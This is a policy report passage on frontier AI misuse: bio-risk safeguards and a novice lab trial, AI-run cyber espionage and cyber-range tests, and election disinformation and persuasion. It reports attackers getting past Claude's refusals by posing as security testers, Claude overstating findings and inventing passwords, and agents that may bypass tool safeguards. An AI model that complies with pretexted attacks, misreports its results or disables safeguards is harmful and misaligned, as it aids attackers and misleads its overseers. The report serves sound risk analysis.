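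The classifiers need extra computing power, which Anthropic calls moderate, and sometimes block legitimate science. Vetted organisations can apply for exemptions. ASL-3 also includes more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer. It treated the system as High in biological and chemical capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says the company had no definitive evidence that the system could do this. The rating nonetheless activated extra safeguards, including refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such measures. OpenAI's *GPT-5*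 gives the same reason for rating the reasoning version of the company's next main model High.

Both companies acted because they could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Acting on that basis takes far less evidence than showing that the model had crossed it. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, recommends OpenAI's decision as a model for other developers because the company did not wait for definitive evidence.

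Anthropic said it might relax the protections if further tests cleared Opus 4, but benchmark scores alone could hardly clear it once models were outscoring experts. Ho and Berg (2025) addressed this problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, within weeks of the Opus 4 release. A high score on a test that measures only knowledge can justify caution, but it cannot show how much a novice would achieve in a laboratory.

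### Safeguards that depend on other people

In July 2025 the Forum surveyed the available protections in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). It sorted them into five classes, each with serious limits:

| Class | What developers do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Remove hazardous material from training data, or try to make a trained model forget it | Useful and dangerous knowledge overlap, and people can sometimes restore what a model has forgotten |
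| Behavioural alignment | Train a model to refuse harmful requests | Jailbreaks can get around refusals, and further training can undo them |
| Detection and intervention | Monitor messages, answers and accounts, and block suspicious use | Users can split a request into harmless-looking parts, and filters can block real research |
| Access control | Verify users, restrict sensitive functions or release a model in stages | Users can fake an identity, and checks burden honest researchers |
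| Support for outside defences | Share information and tools with governments, suppliers and other organisations | Other people have to act on them, and standards vary between countries |

All six members mention refusal training and automated monitoring in their frameworks. Other ideas are experimental, such as teaching a model plausible but false information about weapons so that an attacker's project fails. The Forum warns that this could make the model less reliable in general and mislead legitimate researchers. It recommends combining several safeguards that fail in different ways.

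The fifth class matters most for competition between developers. As training becomes cheaper, more companies will be able to build models that match today's best ones. The Frontier Model Forum says that if those companies add no safeguards, the safeguards on the original models may become obsolete. The Forum's members can still support controls on physical materials and equipment, which attackers would need whichever model they used.

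### A trial with 153 novices

After its small pilot, Anthropic co-sponsored a larger laboratory study through the Forum. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts. The Forum helped pay for the trial, the Forum's director sat on the advisory board that authorised publication, and staff from all six members helped with design or operations. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began.

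The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many probably knew some theory. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together imitated the work of producing a virus, using materials chosen for safety. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions.

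The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested how they could help a novice without that layer of protection. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models before being assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

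The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.759). The risk ratio for AI versus the internet alone is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

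The other measures favoured AI somewhat more. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. But the researchers compared several tasks without adjusting for multiple comparisons, so one significant result is weak evidence. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

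Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that about 28% would succeed with AI, with an interval from about 15% to 52%. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than a registered result, but it is still the best available estimate of the average effect.

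### What the null result can show

The trial's null result may reflect its small size rather than the absence of an effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but far fewer did in either group. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. About 95% of those with AI did not finish the core tasks within eight weeks, which is good reason to doubt that mid-2025 models turned most novices into competent laboratory workers. The trial cannot exclude a smaller effect, which could matter if many people tried.

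The participants' experience helps to explain why high benchmark scores did not lead to success in the laboratory. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made errors on a task requiring detailed design work. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show the hand movements required. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to find it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

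Several features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to acquire materials, and did the tasks separately without having to combine them into a complete project. Other features made success harder. Participants could not study the tasks between sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks, whereas Anthropic's 2025 threshold assumed up to a year. A paid student may also give up sooner than someone determined to cause harm.

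The internet group's results should worry people who rely on tacit knowledge as a defence. Five of its novices completed the core tasks in eight weeks without AI, and more than half of the group learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult. That falls far short of making a weapon, but it suggests that some novices can learn practical skills on their own if they have a laboratory and enough time.

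### Newer models and biological tools

Developers have become less confident that their models fall below the threshold. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it justified ASL-3 by the model's demonstrated capabilities, whereas with Opus 4 it had cited precaution. The company added that it did not know how uplift in an evaluation translates to the real world. Red-team exercises by Google and Anthropic suggested that models sped up experts' research but often confused novices with vague or overly agreeable answers.

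In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. These statements are compatible because a model can be very useful to a skilled team without replacing the rare specialist described in that threshold. The Hong trial does not contradict either one, since it tested novices with models about a year older. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

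The newer models can also operate other software. Outsiders have found it hard to use biological tools, which are specialised AI programs for tasks such as predicting the shape of a protein or helping scientists design one. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, struggled to interpret the output of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-prediction tool. An AI agent could choose the right tool, prepare its inputs and explain the results in ordinary language.

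The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) identifies two dangers in this combination. Agents could let novices use tools that used to require training, and they could help experts design more harmful threats than would otherwise be practical. Tests of a chatbot alone could miss both dangers. The Forum therefore wants developers to evaluate models and tools together and to monitor the agent's whole sequence of actions, since each message may look harmless on its own. It cites experimental work suggesting that safeguards built into the tools will not be enough, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them.

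Better software could reduce the design errors that held participants back in 2025, though it would not give a novice manual skill. More automated laboratories could reduce the amount of manual work. The Hong trial is therefore weaker evidence about agents with biological tools than about chatbots.

### Is the risk overstated?

Sceptics have a reasonable case. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes a December 2024 literature review in which researchers at several universities and at the AI companies Cohere and Mistral concluded that current models and biological tools posed no immediate risk. The Hong trial later found no significant benefit on its main outcome. Batalis points out that biological attacks are too rare for anyone to tell whether lack of knowledge prevents them. If most potential attackers lack the motive, materials or patience, better advice from a model would change little.

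Some of the money and attention might also do more good elsewhere. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Controls on dangerous materials and stronger public health systems would also help against natural outbreaks and attackers who don't use AI.

These arguments are strong against the claim that chatbots already let ordinary people make biological weapons, but weaker against the safeguards developers have adopted. Even a small reduction in the chance of an epidemic justifies a classifier that blocks a narrow set of requests, though it uses some computing power and inconveniences some scientists. Measures with greater drawbacks need better evidence. Manheim suggests leaving the microbiology of infectious diseases out of training data, which would make models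 much harder to misuse but also less useful to people developing treatments and vaccines.

Laboratory trials are also too slow to guide most releases. The participants in the Hong trial finished in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, so the models tested were no longer the companies' best. Unless developers delay releases by several months, they will have to choose safeguards based on benchmarks, red-team exercises and written plans, and find out later whether they were too cautious.

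## Cyberattacks and the restricted release of the strongest models

Hackers already use AI models against real victims, so the evidence on cyber misuse goes beyond tests and forecasts. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers used its own model, Claude, against about 30 organisations.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Its targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

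The group ran Claude as an agent, and Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

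Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators got around the training by claiming to be security professionals testing a client's defences, a common and legitimate job. Anthropic's monitoring detected the sustained activity in mid-September 2025, after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities.

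Outside security researchers doubted that the campaign was as remarkable as Anthropic claimed. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers had not invented anything new. Anthropic left out the technical traces other security teams would need to look for the same intruders and did not explain why it blamed China.

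Some details in Anthropic's own report support the sceptics. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic based the 80 to 90% figure on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, so it describes how much of the activity the model carried out. It does not measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same group would have achieved without Claude. But the evidence of automation is strong, because at its peak the campaign sent several requests per second, far more than a person typing into a chatbot could manage.

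### State and criminal use since then

Within a year, the GTG-1002 way of working had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals, according to the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in drone technology. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it, broke into an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. At one software company, they were stealing data in bulk within hours of getting in.

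Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer assume a sophisticated attack comes from a sophisticated group. It reached a similar view after analysing 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users now stand out more for their ability to coordinate AI systems than for their technical skill.

OpenAI had described a more modest change in October 2025, when it wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain novel offensive capability from its models. Its examples from that month fit this description. OpenAI banned accounts that used ChatGPT to support phishing and write scripts, and whose targets, including Taiwan's semiconductor industry, matched the interests of Chinese intelligence (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who tried to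 use the model to develop malware.

By May 2026, attackers had moved from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* adds that its investigators had, for the first time, found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that they believe AI helped to develop. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first.

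Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026), the most recent of these reports, covers July 2025 to June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), some Chinese state groups use AI to search for software flaws, and Russian groups use it to work faster and on a larger scale. North Korea uses it to create false identities for people who take remote IT jobs abroad. Of the intrusions that Microsoft's responders investigated, 23% began with phishing, up from 7% a year earlier, and 24% began with an exploit against a public-facing application, up from 15%. AI probably contributed to both increases, but the percentages alone cannot show by how much.

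Microsoft partly agrees with OpenAI's earlier view. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* quotes Microsoft researchers as saying that "none of these represent new attack methods", although attacks have grown in scale and speed. Fast attacks can do a great deal of damage even with old methods. The median time between the discovery of a flaw and a working attack on it has fallen well below 24 hours, so an organisation that installs updates monthly can't rely on attackers taking weeks to develop an attack.

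These companies all sell AI models or security services, and they choose which cases to publish. Each sees only part of the problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, so one developer might see a request to translate an email while another sees the code that goes with it. Developers also cannot see how people use open-weight models.

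### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Testers give an unreleased model hacking tasks in a closed environment to help its developer judge how dangerous it might be, because threat reports come too late for this. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has run such tests since 2023.

The AI Security Institute's simpler tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a test system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any exercise at that level.

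Each exercise tests a single skill, whereas a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across several computers. The Institute therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the Institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment.

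The AI Security Institute published a second set of results in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, after Anthropic had given it a newer version of Mythos Preview. The table shows how many attempts each model completed.

| Model | Results published | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | none |
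| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | none |

In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all its attempts, including the failed ones. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same 45% chance of completing The Last Ones on each of their ten attempts, luck alone would still produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, since no model had completed that range before.

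The ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off a security alert carries no penalty. The Institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it is inside, but says it cannot tell whether the model could break through good defences. The tests also understate what the model can do, because the Institute stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, while performance was still improving. An attacker with more money could let the model continue.

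### Were these abilities on trend?

On 4 June 2026, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that the performance of the latest models "does not reflect a sudden jump in model capability". Three weeks earlier, the AI Security Institute, using partly different measures, had written that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" its trends.

The Institute tracks a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. It estimates how long each of its cyber tasks would take a human expert, records how often a model succeeds, and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. The Institute then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

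In November 2025 the Institute estimated the doubling time at 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. A horizon that doubles every 8 months becomes about 2.8 times as long in a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months becomes almost 6 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both curves.

The size of that excess is uncertain. Only six tasks in the Institute's suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The suite can therefore show that such a model is very good but can hardly measure how good. The Institute does not claim to have found a new, faster trend, since two models are too few to establish one. But its February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out.

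Meserole based his argument mainly on benchmark scores and AI's earlier discoveries of unknown software flaws. In early 2025, researchers predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos scored 93%, which he called only slightly above the projection. An AI agent had found an unknown flaw in a common database in 2024, researchers at Berkeley found 15 with the leading models of spring 2025, and a Google agent found about 20 later that summer.

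The software test is weak evidence on this question. It measures programming, which overlaps with hacking but is a different skill. Even a perfect score would also have been only 13 points above the forecast, so the test could not have revealed a large jump. The list of discoveries is more relevant, and it supports Meserole's point that nobody should have been surprised to see models finding serious flaws in 2026.

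*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helps to explain the disagreement by separating finding a flaw from developing an exploit for it. To measure exploit development, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. The version of Mythos Preview released in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Epoch AI could not tell how large the advance in finding flaws was, because earlier models were already good at it and no suitable benchmark existed.

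Meserole's account therefore fits the discovery of flaws reasonably well, but his broader claim that there was no sudden jump does not fit the evidence on exploits. A government that had followed the trend would have expected exploit development of this quality in about November 2026, on Epoch AI's central estimate, but it arrived in April. Meserole used the steady trend to argue that policymakers should have been better prepared. A jump above the trend is an even stronger reason to prepare early.

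### Giving defenders access first

The AI Security Institute sees hacking ability increasingly as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A developer would therefore find it hard to build an excellent programming model that cannot hack, but can more easily control who uses the model first. Early access gives defenders a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

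Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too powerful for general release. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations to secure important software. The project included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

OpenAI had introduced Trusted Access for Cyber two months earlier, in February 2026. Meserole described the two programmes together in his testimony. They are meant to help trusted security professionals find and fix flaws faster, improve tools for responding to attacks, and secure critical infrastructure.

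OpenAI later restricted GPT-6 Astra, the model for which it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Axios reported in September 2026 that the company would limit the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

Anthropic limited a whole model to selected organisations, whereas OpenAI released one and held back some of its abilities. OpenAI's approach lets far more people use the model for ordinary work, but it relies on safeguards that a jailbreak might defeat. Anthropic's approach avoids that problem as long as those organisations protect their access, but it withholds the model from many people who have no interest in hacking.

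Both approaches are compatible with the Frontier Model Forum's report on managing cyber risks, which the Forum published the same month OpenAI started Trusted Access. Developers can limit access as one of the safeguards they add under the process the report describes.

### Results from Project Glasswing

Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Partners were mostly enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

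Some of this increase may have come from higher spending, since a company that suddenly spends far more on searching for flaws will find more of them even with an older model. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, which also suggests that restricting one model does not deny attackers the ability to find flaws.

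Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used code library, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools, and the lead maintainer said he saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was more advanced at finding problems than those tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked software in the world, so it was a hard test. A company that has never searched its code with AI could expect to find much more.

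Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws are that it raises fewer false alarms and better identifies which flaws are serious. Both help because people still have to check the results. If a tool reports 500 flaws and 400 of them are false, a small team might waste weeks checking those 400.

Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. Microsoft expects known but unrepaired flaws to pile up for several years because they are being found faster than they are fixed. AI agents can increasingly write and test fixes, but a hospital may still have to wait for a quiet night to restart its systems, and there may be nobody left to update the software in a twenty-year-old pump.

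### Who gains and who is shut out

Large technology companies gain most directly, because they own much of the important software and employ people who can act on what a model finds. Their customers gain too. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who updates the browser is safer, including people who have never heard of Project Glasswing. The best argument for starting with a few large partners is that giving one software maker access can protect millions of users.

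The benefit is much smaller for organisations that run old or unusual systems. Meserole warned that small and under-resourced operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government are especially exposed. Skilled attackers used to ignore many of them because breaking in was not worth the effort, but automation makes it easier. These operators seldom write their own software, and many would struggle to use a powerful hacking model even if they had one. They may be worse off for a while, because attackers can learn of a flaw from its published fix, which makes anyone slow to install the fix an easier target.

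Honest security workers outside the programmes also lose access to useful help. A freelance tester or a volunteer who maintains an open-source library may have good reasons to make requests that the public model refuses. Developers decide whom to trust, and are likely to find it easier to vet a large firm than an individual with no employer to vouch for them.

Restrictions also make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims. Epoch AI found that some people who thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were relying on results for an early version of the model, not the stronger April version that had gone to Project Glasswing participants. Comparisons by the AI Security Institute and new benchmarks later cleared up the confusion, after the public had argued for weeks about a model that few people could try.

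There is some evidence so far that holding back the strongest models works. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models. It can only report what it detects, but the attackers it caught were using its other models. The protection is limited, because those other models were already on general sale and the attackers used them to steal data from governments and companies.

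A single developer's restrictions also give defenders little time if its rivals are close behind. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones as often in May as Mythos Preview had in April, so Anthropic's lead on this test lasted about a month. OpenAI has its own safeguards, so this does not mean that any customer could have repeated the result, but the time available to defenders depended partly on how OpenAI chose to release its model. Open-weight models set an outer limit on that time, since Microsoft estimates that they are only seven months behind closed models at coordinating attacks.

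In August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats*, the signatories warned of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and expected such attacks to become far more widespread within months. They asked governments to coordinate their defences, share intelligence and provide funding. They also asked frontier developers to improve their own testing and to provide responsible access to models, "significant funding", training and hands-on support.

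These are sensible requests, and small operators most need training and hands-on support. But the letter includes no dollar amounts, which makes it much weaker than Project Glasswing, where Anthropic specified the size of its contribution. Even $100 million in credits pays only for using a model. A small water utility would still need someone to check the findings, install the fixes and keep the water running in the meantime, and the letter does not commit anyone to paying for that.

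## Disinformation and the 2024 election accord

More than two years before the open letter on cyberattacks, the largest AI developers made a joint promise about disinformation (false information spread on purpose) in elections. More than four billion people in over 40 countries were due to vote in 2024, and faked recordings had already appeared in two campaigns. In Slovakia in September 2023, an audio clip seemed to catch a leading candidate claiming to rig the vote. In January 2024, a recording imitating President Biden discouraged Democrats in New Hampshire from voting in the state's primary. OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) describes both recordings as apparently AI-generated.

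### The Munich accord

Twenty companies announced the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. TV Technology's *Major Tech Companies Pledge to Combat Deceptive AI Content in 2024 Elections* (2024) lists Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X among them, and the number of signatories later grew to 27. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed. Unlike a forum of model developers, the accord could also include the social networks where fakes spread. Midjourney, a popular image generator, was not among the first twenty signatories, so users could still try it if a signatory refused their request.

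Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) contains eight commitments. The companies agreed to develop ways of identifying AI-generated content and tracing its origin, and to assess their own models for the risk of election fakes. They would try to detect and respond to such fakes on their platforms. They would also share tools and warning signs with each other, publish their policies, consult outside experts and support public education.

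The accord's wording gives companies a lot of room. They promised to work "toward" attaching machine-readable information to generated content "as appropriate". They did not promise to take fakes down, since adding a label or context would also count as a response. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies", according to PBS. PBS thought the vagueness had probably helped to win over such a varied group of companies. This seems right, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of the accord's strength.

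The accord also has a narrow scope. It covers convincing audio, video and images that fake the words or actions of candidates and election officials, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. It excludes written text, although chatbots produce text more easily than anything else. It also excludes models meant for research or mainly for business customers. The accord mentions that people can deceive voters with "cheapfakes", older kinds of manipulation that need no AI, but the commitments do not cover them. All eight commitments ran only "through 2024".

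### How provenance data works

The main technical measure in the accord is provenance data, a record of where a file came from. The accord gives two examples, Google's SynthID watermark and a standard for signed metadata from the industry coalition C2PA.

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a crowded polling station. Signed metadata then works as follows:

1. The generator writes a short record stating that AI made the picture, which tool made it and when.
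2. Software calculates a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Any change to the picture produces a different hash.
3. The company signs the record and the hash with a secret digital key and attaches them to the file.
4. When someone posts the picture on a social network, the network calculates the hash again and checks the signature against the company's public certificate.
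5. If both checks succeed, the network can label the picture as AI-generated. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed record, so that the file carries its history with it.

The record is attached to the file but is not part of the picture, so it is easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without the record, and some apps discard metadata when they compress an upload. Anyone can also remove the record deliberately in seconds, as the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, warned in 2024. A watermark is harder to lose because it is a faint pattern in the pixels or the sound. It can survive a screenshot, but heavy editing can damage it, and a network needs the right detector to read it.

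AI-generated content often has no record of its origin to begin with. A person who runs an open-weight image model can switch the marking off. Even when a social network receives a valid record, it may never show it to users. The New Hampshire recording reached voters by telephone, so they had no file to check.

A missing record is therefore very weak evidence that an image is fake, especially since most genuine photographs don't have one either. A valid record shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it cannot show that a caption is true. Provenance data is most useful to honest publishers who want to prove where their material came from. It is much less useful against people who intend to deceive, and the accord itself states that no combination of such methods can fully solve the problem.

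### What the signatories reported

A year after the signing, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined what the 27 companies said they had done. In May 2024 Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the companies about their progress, and 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half supplied an update for the accord's website that September, and 12 replied when the Brennan Center asked in December. On average, the reports addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times.

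Some answers were more specific than others. Google reported contributing €25 million to a fund for fact-checkers, while X wrote that its "safety teams remain alert" to manipulation but did not say what those teams did about it. The Brennan Center (2025) also published its rating sheets. According to the one for Firefly, Adobe's image generator, the company concentrates on provenance because it believes current detection technology does not work well.

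The Brennan Center accepted every company's claims without checking them, so a good rating does not establish that a company kept its promise. A company that reported nothing may also have done useful work. Nobody outside the companies could verify what they did, because the accord had no reporting duty, common measures or audits. The Brennan Center suggested that signatories to any future accord pay into a shared fund for independent audits. Companies of this size could easily afford it, and audits would correct the accord's worst defect.

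The commitments lapsed at the end of 2024, but AI-generated election disinformation continued. Just Security reported that a Russian-linked network of websites was spreading it ahead of Germany's election in February 2025. In June 2026, Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) asked technology companies to commit to the accord for future elections, which suggests that they had not jointly renewed it. The letter also asked for labels on AI content and regular transparency reports, and noted that some companies' stated policies might already meet many of its requests.

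### Why developers disagree about persuasion

The accord treats disinformation as a problem of fake recordings. A chatbot can also change people's minds in an ordinary written conversation. Developers disagree about whether their safety frameworks should count this ability as a severe risk.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

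In the new version, OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as the provenance standards and state laws it supports. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

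Shyam Krishna, a researcher in AI policy, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI "appears to be shifting its approach". The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argued against removing persuasion from the framework. He noted that the old framework's highest level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Since OpenAI once considered such a model possible, it should explain to the public why it no longer needs to test for one.

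Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The level is still in the current version, but Google DeepMind (2026) calls it "exploratory". To study manipulation, the company measures people's attitudes and then randomly assigns them to one of three groups. One group uses no AI, another talks to a model that Google has told to manipulate, and a third talks to a model without that explicit instruction. The researchers then measure attitudes and behaviour again. They want to know how well manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it.

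The EU's code of practice takes the same position as Google. OpenAI covers manipulation in its compliance framework but not in its main voluntary one, the Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting that framework, but the reasons concerned cyberattacks and the behaviour of its own agents, and there is no sign yet that the new version will cover persuasion again. OpenAI has since reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that, by the company's own account, current models do not yet fully follow the new text.

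### Experiments on persuasive power

Two large studies in 2025 showed that chatbots can shift political opinions. In one, published in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 models about 707 political issues. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive and better instructions up to 27%, while tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

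The other study, by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points.

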